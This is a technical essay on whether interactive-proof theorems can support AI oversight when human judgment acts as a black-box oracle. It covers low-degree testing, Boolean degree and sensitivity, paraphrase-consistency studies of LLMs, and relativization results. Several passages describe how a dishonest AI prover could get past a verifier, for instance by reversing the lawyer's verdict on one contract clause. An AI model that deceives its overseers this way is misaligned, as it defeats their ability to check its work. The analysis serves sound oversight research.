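Of the three readings, probability has the clearest meaning, and people can estimate it. So it is natural to ask whether the proofs could use real numbers instead of a finite field. The trouble is that estimates have errors, and recovering one value from others magnifies them. For a polynomial h of degree at most d,

$$h(0)=\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}(-1)^{i+1}\binom{d+1}{i}\,h(i).$$

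The absolute values of the multipliers add up to 2^(d+1) − 1, so if every answer is off by at most ε, the result can be off by as much as (2^(d+1) − 1)ε. For d = 3, this is 15ε.

Suppose we want the majority's decision on the vote (1,1,0), and we move from there towards (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) in four equal steps, so that every query is a set of probabilities:

| Step | Probabilities of a yes vote | Chance of a yes majority | Multiplier |
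|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875, 0.925, 0.05 | 0.818 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.670 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.775, 0.15 | 0.549 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.450 | −1 |

With exact values, the weighted sum is 1, which means yes. If each estimate is off by 0.04 in the least favourable direction, the sum is 0.4, which is closer to no.

For the clinic, with d = 20, the factor is 2,097,151, so we could tell a yes from a no only if every answer were accurate to about 0.0000002. Random, independent errors partly cancel, but they still grow by a factor of about 730,000. If we estimated the answers by sampling forms, we would need about two trillion forms for each of the 21 answers to bring the standard error of the result down to 0.25, and only 1,048,576 different forms exist.

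Spacing the queries better, with points bunched towards the two ends of the interval from 1 to 21, lowers the factor for d = 20 to about 3,600. No method that uses answers from this interval can do better in the worst case, however many it collects, because a polynomial of degree 20 can stay between −1 and 1 on the whole interval and reach about 3,600 at 0. Answers whose errors follow a small multiple of this polynomial can't be distinguished from a different set of true answers.

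Complex numbers avoid the problem. Das and colleagues recover a polynomial from its values at roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 around 0. The weights then all have the same size and their sizes add up to 1, so this step does not magnify errors. In the majority example, t = 1 is the point (0.5, 0.7, 0.2), and the value at (1,1,0) is the average of the values at t = 1, i, −1 and −i. Those values are 0.45, 0.69 − 0.74i, 2.17 and 0.69 + 0.74i, which average to 1. But at t = i the first reviewer votes yes with "probability" 1 − 0.5i, and nobody can estimate how often such a reviewer is in the majority.

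### What approximate tests tolerate

Self-correction assumes the answers are close to some low-degree polynomial. A low-degree test checks this by querying related points and seeing whether the values satisfy the relation that such a polynomial would. For linear functions, the relation is f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, by Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), began the study of such tests for inexact answers. According to Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, its methods handled linear functions, logarithms and exponentiation, on domains where adding two inputs always gives another input. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld then extended the approach to polynomials and to finite sets of fractions, where a sum may fall outside the set. They allowed the same fixed error at every input.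 An exact self-corrector takes the most common of many results, but inexact results may all differ slightly, so their self-corrector took the median.

For linear functions, the tests tolerate noise well. Kiwi and colleagues consider a program f on a range of whole numbers, where f(x + y) and f(x) + f(y) differ by more than β for at most one pair in 384. They prove that, on a smaller range, f is within 34β of a linear function for at least five sixths of the inputs. The factor 34 does not depend on the size of the range. They also allow errors that grow with the input, but more slowly than the input.

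Higher degrees are harder to test. In *The Stability of a General Functional Equation*, Baker proved a theorem that covers the relation among d + 2 evenly spaced values of a polynomial of degree d. If a function satisfies the relation to within δ everywhere, each term in the relation is within 2^(d+2) · δ of a polynomial of degree at most d. For d = 20, the largest multiplier in the relation is 352,716, and dividing by it shows that the function itself is within about 12δ of such a polynomial. That is a good guarantee, but if the answers may be off by ε, the relation may be off by 2²¹ε, and a test that allows this much error guarantees only that the function is within about 25 million ε of such a polynomial. The theorem also requires the relation to hold throughout an unbounded space, and probabilities exist only inside the cube.

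Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, dealt with many variables. With exact answers, their test needs a number of queries that depends on the degree and on the share of wrong answers it must detect, but not on the number of variables. With inexact answers, it distinguishes functions that are everywhere within α of a polynomial of degree d from functions that often differ by more than β from every such polynomial, provided that

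$$\beta\ \ge\ 2^{(2n)^{O(d)}}R^d\,\alpha,$$

where R is the radius of a ball that contains most of the inputs. For a fixed degree, this means that the number of correct bits in each answer must grow polynomially with n. For n = d = 20, even if the constant hidden in O(d) were 1, it would mean about 10³² bits. This is what the proof guarantees, and a better analysis might need far fewer.

One difficulty is that real space has no uniform distribution, so the queries cannot be uniformly random the way they are in a finite field. Arora and colleagues instead draw points from a bell-shaped distribution, work in a small ball at its centre, where the distribution is nearly flat, and extrapolate outwards.

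Even with a prover, the verifier needs precise answers. In the approximate sumcheck protocol of Bitan and colleagues, the verifier can draw all its random values from between 0 and 1, so its last question is about ordinary probabilities, and the panel could estimate the answer from real forms. But the smallest error the protocol can rule out is about 2^O(vd) times the error in the parties' arithmetic, for v variables of degree d each. By their general bound, the verifier would need the last probability to about 19 decimal places to have at least an even chance of rejecting a count of the clinic's prescriptions that is wrong by 1% of the forms. A computer can easily handle such precision. In their example with 2³⁰ items, the 111 extra bits fit in two more machine words. A panel could supply the probability that precisely only by deciding every form, but its decisions on 10,000 random forms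 would give the count to about 1% without any prover.

### Correction with real questions only

If the degree is low enough, a method can also avoid the meaningless points altogether. Suppose the panel scores each form by starting from a base value and adding a fixed number of points for each ticked box. Such a score has degree 1. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a method that recovers the score of any form from the scores of other real forms, even if nearly a quarter of all scores are wrong. The number of forms it uses grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of boxes, while two queries are enough on a line in a finite field. If the scores are real numbers and the share of wrong ones is below roughly one divided by that logarithm, slightly fewer forms are enough, and no method can improve on that number by more than a constant factor. *Low Degree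 Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024) extends the approach to higher degrees, including polynomials over the real numbers.

The panel's yes/no decisions have no such guarantee. Every possible list of decisions about 20 boxes has degree at most 20, so that bound alone allows either answer for each decision, whatever the others are.

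## How strongly the answers to different questions constrain each other

Degree is a property of a family of questions, not of a single question. The lower the degree, the more the answers to some questions in the family determine the answers to the rest.

Suppose the panel's decisions on forms with 20 tick-boxes had degree at most 3. Their multilinear polynomial would contain only terms with up to three boxes, and there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 such terms. The panel's decisions on the 1,351 forms with up to three ticks would determine every coefficient. The blank form gives the constant term, each form with one tick then gives the coefficient of that box, each form with two ticks gives the coefficient of that pair, and so on. Anyone who knew those decisions could calculate the panel's decisions on the other 1,047,225 forms.

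| Degree at most | Decisions that determine all the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 19 | 1,048,575 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

At degree 19, only one condition is left. The number of yes decisions on forms with an even number of ticks must equal the number on forms with an odd number, because the coefficient of the term with all 20 boxes is the first number minus the second. Only about 0.08% of all possible lists of decisions meet even this condition, so a panel that decided by tossing coins would almost certainly produce degree 20.

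### Two senses of "low"

In an interactive proof, 20 counts as a low degree because it is much smaller than the field. Every list of decisions has an extension that meets this standard, so meeting it doesn't constrain the decisions. To predict one real decision from a modest number of others, we need the degree to be low compared with the number of boxes. Whether it is that low depends on how the panel decides.

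From here on, "degree" means the degree over the real numbers. The degree is the same modulo a prime above 2ⁿ, because the nonzero coefficients are whole numbers too small to be divisible by the prime. Over a small field, it can be lower.

### How many details can matter

Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, showed that a yes/no function of low degree can depend on only a few of its inputs. In the usual form of their theorem, a function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) inputs. A function depends on an input if changing that input alone changes the answer in at least one case. For d = 3 the limit is 12, so if the panel's decisions had degree 3, at least eight of the 20 boxes would never affect the decision for any patient.

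*A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) outlines the proof, which uses the influence of each box. A box's influence is the share of forms on which changing that box changes the decision.

- The influences add up to at most d. To see this, write yes and no as −1 and 1, and the function as a weighted sum of parities of groups of boxes. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the total influence is the average group size, weighted by these squares. No group has more than d boxes.
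- Every box that matters has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1). Subtract the polynomial with the box unticked from the polynomial with it ticked. The difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − 1, and such a polynomial is nonzero on at least that share of the Boolean points.

Dividing d by 1/2^(d−1) gives the theorem's limit of d·2^(d−1) relevant inputs. This limit is close to the true maximum for small degrees. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018) constructs functions of degree d with 3·2^(d−1) − 2 relevant inputs. For d = 3, that is 10 inputs, compared with the limit of 12.

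The limit grows so fast with degree that it soon rules out very little. A question that depends on 1,000 details must have degree at least 8, and one that depends on a million must have degree at least 17. For example, suppose three boxes record which of eight departments a patient is in, and each department decides by its own single test. The decision depends on 11 boxes but has degree 4, because only one test matters for any given patient, so each term involves only the three department boxes and one test.

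### How many details can matter in one case

The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of inputs that could each, on its own, reverse the answer in some single case. In the example of the departments it is at most 4. At the opposite extreme is parity, where changing any input reverses the answer in every case, so the sensitivity is n. Its polynomial is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-2x_i)\Bigr),$$

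which has degree n. Parity nevertheless has a great deal of structure. In a field where 1 + 1 = 0, it is simply the sum of the inputs, with degree 1, and this is why it has the self-reduction that Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe. A high degree over the real numbers therefore rules out one kind of relation between the answers, but not every kind.

Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that the sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree. So if no case has more than s details that could each reverse the answer alone, the degree is at most s². Earlier results that Huang cites show that the sensitivity is also at most the square of the degree, so if one case has 100 such details, the degree is at least 10.

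Huang's short proof settled a question that had been open for almost thirty years. Suppose a function of n bits has degree n. (A function of lower degree can be reduced to this case by picking a term of the highest degree and setting all the bits outside it to 0.) The yes answers are then split unequally between inputs with an even number of ones and inputs with an odd number. Mark every input that has an odd number of ones and the answer yes, or an even number and the answer no. Because the split is unequal, either the marked or the unmarked inputs make up more than half of the total. Two inputs in the same group that differ in one bit always have different answers. It is therefore enough to show that any group of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the group.

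Gotsman and Linial had found this reformulation in 1992. Huang gave each edge of the cube a plus or minus sign so that the matrix of signs, multiplied by itself, is n times the identity matrix. Half of the sign matrix's eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n. If we take any group of more than half the corners and keep only their rows and columns, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. No eigenvalue of a matrix with entries 0, 1 and −1 can exceed the largest number of nonzero entries in a row. Here each row's nonzero entries correspond to a corner's neighbours in the group, so some corner has at least √n of them.

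Many natural questions have high sensitivity. If a drug is safe only for patients with none of n conditions, adding any one condition to a patient who has none reverses the answer, and the degree is n. The same holds for a program that is secure only if none of its n parts has a flaw. Nisan and Szegedy give an example whose degree is lower than its sensitivity. The function a + b + c − ab − bc − ca is 1 when one or two of its three inputs are 1, and it has degree 2, although changing any of the three inputs changes the answer when all are 0. Feeding the outputs of three copies into a fourth, and repeating this until there are 81 inputs, gives a function of degree 16. Changing any of the 81 inputs still changes the answer when all are 0.

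A single kind of close case is enough to raise the degree. Suppose 100 reviewers vote and a proposal needs at least 51 yes votes to pass. If they vote at random, on average about eight of them could have changed the result by switching their own vote. But when exactly 51 vote yes, any one of those 51 could have. Nisan and Szegedy cite a theorem of von zur Gathen and Roche that if n + 1 is prime, every non-constant function of n yes-or-no votes that depends only on the number of yes votes has degree n. Since 101 is prime, the degree here is 100.

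The degree can be lower if the polynomial only has to be within 1/3 of the right answer in every case. For "none of n conditions", it falls to the order of √n. For parity, it doesn't fall at all. Averaging such a polynomial over all inputs with the same number of ones gives a polynomial in that number, of no higher degree. The averaged polynomial must cross 1/2 between each count and the next, which makes n crossings, so its degree is at least n. Nisan and Szegedy proved that for every yes/no function, the exact degree is at most a constant times the eighth power of the approximate degree.

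### How the encoding changes the degree

Re-encoding the form can change a question's degree greatly, even without appending the answer. Suppose the clinic replaces each box with a bit that records whether the number of ticks up to and including that box is odd. A clerk could do this and could recover the original form. The parity of the whole form is now the last bit, so its degree falls from 20 to 1. But whether the fifth box is ticked now depends on both the fourth and fifth bits, so the degree of that question rises from 1 to 2.

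At the other extreme, the clinic could number the forms and represent each one by a single field element. Suppose P is a polynomial in one variable that equals 0 or 1 at all 2ⁿ of these elements and takes both values. Then P(P − 1) is zero at all of them. It is not the zero polynomial, and its degree is twice that of P. Since a nonzero polynomial has at most as many roots as its degree,

$$2\deg P\ \ge\ 2^n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \deg P\ \ge\ 2^{n-1}.$$

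For the clinic, the degree is at least 524,288, whereas with tick-boxes it is at most 20. Both degrees are small compared with 2¹²⁸, so a random point would still be a good test. With the higher degree, however, a prover might have to send half a million coefficients in one message. For texts of 1,000 characters, the degree would be at least 2⁷⁹⁹⁹.

Forms with several options per question lie in between. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, extended the theorem of Nisan and Szegedy to features with q ≥ 3 possible values, where the degree is the largest number of features that any term combines. The number of relevant features is at most

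$$\frac{2q(q^2+4q+1)}{(q-1)^4}\,q^d.$$

If every feature is a score from 0 to 9, a decision of degree 3 can depend on at most 429 of them.

Questions in ordinary language have no agreed encoding, and the standard computer codes for characters have little to do with meaning. The codes for "1" and "9" differ in one bit, so changing that bit turns a dose of 1 mg into 9 mg. A list of 50 drugs, each safe at 1 mg and dangerous at 9 mg, is safe only if this bit is right for every drug, so the question of whether the list is safe has degree at least 50. Conversely, "one milligram" and "1 mg" have completely different codes, although the answer must be the same for both.

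Encoding a question as a list of relevant features would be better than encoding it as characters. But people would have to decide which features are relevant and whether each is present, which may be most of the work of answering. Features such as moral factors may also still interact. A question in English has no definite degree until people agree on an encoding.

### Fitting a model's output with few interactions

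Some experiments suggest that the outputs of language models are approximately of low degree, in a limited sense. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) splits one prompt into n words or sentences and replaces some of them with a marker for missing text. Each of the 2ⁿ ways to do this is a Boolean point, and the function's value at that point is the model's score for a particular answer. SPEX looks for a small number of parities, each usually involving at most about five of the words or sentences, whose weighted sum predicts the score. For example, it finds that "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress" have a joint effect beyond their separate effects.

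The researchers measured accuracy by R² over 10,000 random maskings of each prompt. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods, which give every part a fixed contribution.

| Task | Length of prompt | R², SPEX | R², additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
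| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used only 82 terms on average, out of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, which indicates a lot of structure. But the models were small. The reviews used a classifier called DistilBERT, and the other tasks used a version of Llama with three billion parameters. SPEX also needed about 16,000 to 43,000 model queries per prompt.

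*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. It relies on the observation that when a group of parts has a strong joint effect, the groups formed by leaving out one part usually do too. The method therefore first fits a collection of decision trees, which build up interactions one part at a time, and then reads the terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews and image captions, and the fits were roughly 15–25% more accurate than additive ones.

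*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which such a fit, with only a few terms, approximates a model's output on all maskings of a prompt. One condition is that interactions among very many parts of the prompt are negligible, which is part of what we would like to find out.

A low-degree polynomial can predict the answers with a nearly perfect R² even when the exact polynomial has a high degree. For example, the question of whether the clinic's first box is ticked has degree 1. Reversing the answer on a single form raises the degree to 20, because the weight of that form contains all 20 boxes, but the original polynomial still predicts the answers with an R² of about 0.999996. An average over random points can hide this error completely, while a dishonest prover could choose exactly that form.

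The average is also taken mostly over incomplete prompts, since a random masking removes about half the words. The fit therefore mostly predicts how the model reacts to texts with many missing words, and the complete prompt, which is the actual question, is only one of the 2ⁿ points. And because SPEX predicts the model's score, it can fit a wrong answer as well as a right one. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, got the answer wrong 92% of the time, and SPEX traced the mistake partly to a joint effect of four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

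Finally, each fit applies to one prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated their fits on the same multiple-choice questions after trivial changes to the surrounding text, such as "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Part of this instability may come from describing interactions with AND and OR instead of parities. Kang and colleagues avoided AND because it can amplify small variations in the output. Still, anyone using a fit from one prompt to check the answer to another would first have to show that the fit also holds for the second prompt.

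### Rewording the question

Rewording is a simpler test of how far answers constrain each other, because two versions of the same question should get the same answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. It graded each answer, for instance as right, wrong or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. For GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the two differed on 13.9% of short factual questions and 3.1% of school mathematics problems. The highest rate for any model was about 23%, and in the worst case 47% of questions got conflicting grades across wordings. Overall accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, because gains and losses cancelled out. Larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before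 answering. Some of the changes in grade may be justified, since human annotators did not accept every paraphrase as asking exactly the same thing.

With moral questions, the kind of change matters a great deal. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged the original posts and edited versions:

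- Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, reversed or altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of the posts when asked again.
- Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.
- Changing the instructions had the largest effect. When the researchers moved them, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

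Other recent studies found less sensitivity to wording. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models made decisions about clinical cases involving conflicting values. Paraphrases changed fewer than 9% of the decisions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the identical question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found no reliable shift in four models' choices about what to protect first, although it tested only one style of paraphrase.

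People also give inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die.

Steadiness under paraphrase would be useful to an overseer, but it does not imply a low degree, because the degree also depends on how the answer responds to edits that change the meaning. In the clinical study, the decisions changed far more often, as they should, when the researchers reversed the values at stake. A model that understood every paraphrase perfectly would still have to change its answer whenever a 1 became a 9 in the list of 50 doses, and that alone makes the degree at least 50.

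## What the theorems say when the judge is a black box

Even if we agreed on an encoding, we would still not know how people reach their answers. When nobody can write down how a source of answers works, as with a lawyer's judgment, complexity theorists model it as an oracle. A computation can query the oracle and use its answers, with each query counting as one step, but it cannot inspect how the oracle produces them.

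*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a contract with 1,000 clauses. The contract is acceptable only if a lawyer, who serves as the oracle, would approve every clause. A simple program could check this by asking the lawyer 1,000 questions. The overseer wants the AI system to prove that the program would answer yes, with far fewer questions to the lawyer.

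Shamir's theorem seems to promise such a proof. The argument that it doesn't apply here runs as follows:

1. The final authority on the AI system's work is human judgment, which overseers can consult but cannot write down as a formula.
2. A proof system for claims about such judgments must therefore work with an oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives.
3. With almost every oracle, there are claims in PSPACE that a single prover cannot prove to a polynomial-time verifier.
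4. So Shamir's theorem does not carry over to oversight by human judgment.

The statement about almost every oracle is a theorem. The rest is open to dispute, because someone could replace the human judges with a model whose circuit is known, or argue that human judgments have enough structure to make up for the missing formula.

A result relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. With an oracle A available to everyone, PSPACE^A is the class of claims that a polynomial-space computer can settle, and IP^A is the class that a single prover can prove to a verifier. Most results in complexity theory relativize, because their proofs only require one machine to simulate another, and the simulating machine can pass any query on to the oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson limit queries in both classes to polynomial length, because otherwise the polynomial-space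 computer could make queries too long for the verifier to write down, and the comparison would be trivial.

### Reversing one answer

In 1986, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle with which some claims in coNP have no interactive proof, as Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. A claim in coNP is a claim that something never happens, such as "no form leads the panel to prescribe the drug". Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that some of these claims have no interactive proof even without the oracle. Three years later, Lund and colleagues proved that they all do. Because of the 1986 oracle, that proof could not relativize.

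Fortnow and Sipser designed their oracle for the purpose. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that an oracle whose answers are independent coin tosses also separates IP from PSPACE, with probability one. The proof uses parity. In the clinic's case, the claim would be that the panel prescribes the drug on an odd number of the 1,048,576 possible forms. A computer with little memory can check this by asking about each form in turn and keeping one bit that records whether the count so far is odd.

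Suppose a verifier could check, with a prover's help, the claim that any given panel prescribes on an odd number of forms. It must accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability above 2/3, and a false claim with probability below 1/3, whatever the prover does. If the claim is true, reversing the panel's decision on any one form makes the number even and the claim false, but the prover can keep the same strategy. The verifier can detect the change only by asking the panel about that form, so it must do so with probability above 1/3 for its probability of accepting to fall from above 2/3 to below 1/3.

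The same reasoning applies to every other form. The verifier must therefore ask about more than 349,525 forms on average, even if the prover knows all the panel's decisions and has unlimited computing power. With n boxes the number is 2ⁿ/3, which is too many for a polynomial-time verifier.

To extend this to random oracles, Chang and colleagues show that any verifier, once n is large enough, is wrong about parity for at least a third of all possible lists of answers. They then choose input lengths so far apart that the verifier, when run on one length, never reads the answers for the next. The chance that it is right on all of the first i lengths is at most (2/3)ⁱ, which approaches zero as i grows. There are only countably many verifiers, so with probability one, all of them fail on a random oracle.

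They prove the same for coNP with a different claim. For 20 boxes, the claim could be that, in each of 1,024 separate blocks of ten forms, the panel declines to prescribe on at least one form. If the panel tossed coins, each block would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating the claim, so the claim would be true about 37% of the time. Again, a verifier that asks few questions is unlikely to find a block that makes the claim false.

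The sumcheck protocol fails because it ends with a question the panel cannot answer. The parity argument rules out every single-prover protocol, including sumcheck.

### How much a random oracle resembles a judge

According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb leaves open exactly which results count as failing to relativize. It applies only when people, or something equally opaque, make the final judgment. If an ordinary program can check the answer, the algebraic proofs work as usual. A result that relativizes may still be useless for oversight, because an oracle shared by both sides represents only what people cannot explain about their own judgments, and an AI system may have intuitions of its own that it cannot explain. A protocol that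 worked without relativizing would be welcome, since methods that fail to relativize are often more powerful.

Theorists have also learned to be careful with random oracles. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed that any relation between complexity classes that holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. Shamir's theorem, together with the parity argument, contradicts this. Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed it, because a random oracle, unlike an empty one, contains a huge amount of information, and one can design a problem that exploits how that information is accessed.

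The result also depends on how certain the verifier must be. Chang and colleagues consider a verifier that only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false ones with probability below one half, however small the margin. Then a single prover can prove everything in PSPACE, whatever the oracle. But the margin may be exponentially small, so an overseer would learn almost nothing from one run and would need an infeasible number of repetitions.

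The parity argument does not require human judgments to be random, which they clearly are not. It compares two panels that differ on a single form, and it works whenever the overseer cannot rule out either one. To escape it, we must either assume something that excludes such pairs or restrict ourselves to computations whose result does not depend on any single answer. Chen and colleagues have protocols for such computations.

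A low degree over the real numbers would rule out such pairs. If the panel's decisions on 20 boxes had degree at most 3, any two different panels would disagree on at least 131,072 forms, an eighth of the total, and a few random forms would probably tell them apart. Human judgment plausibly has some structure, but the argument stands until someone identifies a structure that separates the possible judges this widely.

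### What a low-degree extension would buy

Aaronson and Wigderson proved a positive counterpart to these results. Let Ã be an extension of the oracle A in which no variable appears to more than a fixed power. Then

$$\mathsf{PSPACE}^{A}\subseteq\mathsf{IP}^{\tilde A}.$$

If the verifier can query the extension Ã at field points, a single prover can prove any claim that a polynomial-space computer could settle by querying the original oracle A. The protocol is the usual one, except that in the last step the verifier queries Ã wherever its formula contains a query to A.

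For the counting version, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most L³d/p, where L is the length of the formula, d is the highest power of any variable in Ã, and p is the size of the prime field. With L = 1,000, a multilinear extension (d = 1) and p near 2¹²⁸, this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The verifier makes about one query for each place where the formula consults the oracle, even though the claim may be about exponentially many judgments.

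If human judgment could be arithmetized, an overseer could check a claim such as "for every objection to this plan there is a reply that the judge would accept", with many rounds of objection and reply, by obtaining a few trusted values at field points. The overseer would not need a second AI system to argue the other side.

In the theorem, the claim concerns a computation that uses A, while the verifier has access to Ã, the extension of A. Aaronson and Wigderson could not prove the corresponding result with Ã on both sides, because a computation might use the extension's values in non-algebraic ways, such as reading the fifth binary digit of a value. That digit is a new yes/no function, and the verifier would need an extension of it too.

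Fortnow had earlier solved this problem with a recursive construction. It starts with any set of yes/no questions and takes the set's multilinear extension. It then turns each binary digit of the extension's values into a yes/no question, adds these questions to the oracle, and extends again, repeating forever. IP equals PSPACE when both have access to the resulting oracle. The starting set is arbitrary, so it could consist of human judgments. But even at the first stage, a lawyer acting as the oracle would have to know binary digits of the extension's values at points that don't correspond to any written clause.

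Theorists have disagreed about which feature of ordinary computation makes these proofs possible. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani proposed local checkability, which means that one can check a computation with many small tests, each looking at only a small part of it. Fortnow showed that local checkability holds relative to every oracle if the checker may point to a question in the written proof instead of copying it out. This supports the view that a black box removes the algebra but still lets one check a computation step by step.

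Aaronson and Wigderson said that results like theirs "algebrize", and they used the idea mainly to show what existing techniques cannot prove. In *Affine Relativization*, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) objected that the definition covers only statements that one class contains or doesn't contain another, and that nobody has shown that combining two algebrizing statements always gives a third. They instead required a proof to hold for every oracle obtained by applying a particular error-correcting code to a list of answers, with everyone using the same oracle. The theorem that PSPACE is contained in IP has such a proof. These proofs would therefore work with a judge whose answers were already encoded this way, so that reversing one underlying verdict would change a great many answers.

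A recent construction shows how much information the extra answers contain. In *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*, Goldin, Lombardi and Morimae (2026) wanted a random function about which a prover could still prove things. A random oracle alone was not enough, so they added a second oracle that reports whether the number of solutions to a problem about the function is odd or even. In a field where 1 + 1 = 0, every binary digit of the extension's value is the parity of some set of answers, so this second oracle can supply the values the verifier needs. A judge who could answer at field points would have to know such parities, but in the clinic's case no verifier could check the parity of such an enormous number of verdicts.

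### Checking a thousand judgments with one query

Overseers may need much less than PSPACE. For the contract, checking 1,000 judgments with a handful of questions would be enough. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) showed that a random oracle prevents even this. For computations of t steps that consult the oracle, no verifier can in general use a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover and a dishonest prover has limited computing power. If the claim is that some solution exists, the prover's messages must also grow at least in proportion to t, even when the verifier may make many queries.

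The assumption about computing power doesn't help because cheating takes no more work than being honest. Suppose a lawyer would reject clause 417 and approve all the others. The dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program but replaces the lawyer's answer on clause 417 with its opposite. A verifier that checks 50 of the 1,000 clauses with the lawyer will miss a bad clause in a random position at least 95% of the time.

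Barbara and colleagues point out that their method doesn't work for low-degree oracles, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Cryptographers had already built short proofs for random oracles extended to a low degree, and these are secure against provers with limited computing power. No one knows whether any are secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

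Chen and colleagues use the same property in a protocol that needs only one oracle query. They want to avoid debate because it relies on two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Their protocol is for a program that asks the oracle S questions, where a polynomial P of degree d gives the oracle's answers.

1. The prover runs the program and records the questions x₁, …, x_S and the answers.
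2. It constructs a query polynomial G with G(i) = xᵢ for each i, and an answer polynomial F, which is P applied to G. The degree of F is at most S·d.
3. It sends the verifier a short commitment to each polynomial. A commitment prevents the prover from changing the polynomial later, but lets it reveal the value at any point together with a proof that the value is correct.
4. It proves that the program accepts if its i-th question is G(i) and the i-th answer is F(i). This proof needs no oracle, because the questions and answers are now ordinary data.
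5. The verifier draws a random field element u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u).
6. The verifier asks the oracle for its answer at G(u) and accepts only if the answer equals F(u).

If F differs from P applied to G, the two are equal at no more than S·d points. The prover therefore escapes detection with probability at most S·d/q, where q is the number of field elements, unless it can break the commitment. The commitment relies on a lattice problem being hard, so the guarantee does not cover provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and of a single question, apart from a security factor.

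As a small example of the test, working modulo 11, suppose there are four questions, encoded as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge answers yes to 1 and 2. The polynomial P(z) = z(3 − z)/2 gives these answers. The program queries the judge on questions 1 and 3 and accepts only if both answers are yes, so it should reject. The query polynomial is G(i) = 2i − 1, and the correct answer polynomial is −2i² + 5i − 2, which equals 1 at i = 1 and 0 at i = 2. A dishonest prover instead commits to the constant F(i) = 1, claiming that both answers are yes.

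If the verifier draws u = 5, the prover must reveal G(5) = 9 and F(5) = 1. To check these values, the verifier needs P(9), but the judge can answer only four questions, and 9 is not one of them. If the judge could return P(9) = 6, the verifier would reject because 6 does not match 1. With such answers available, the prover would escape detection only if u were 1 or 7.

### Which encoding the theorem needs

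Chen and colleagues deal with this by stipulating that access to a low-degree oracle means access to its polynomial, so the parties may query the polynomial's value at any field element. The convention is clearly stated and the proof is correct. But the convention assumes a trusted source of values at field points, which human judgment does not provide.

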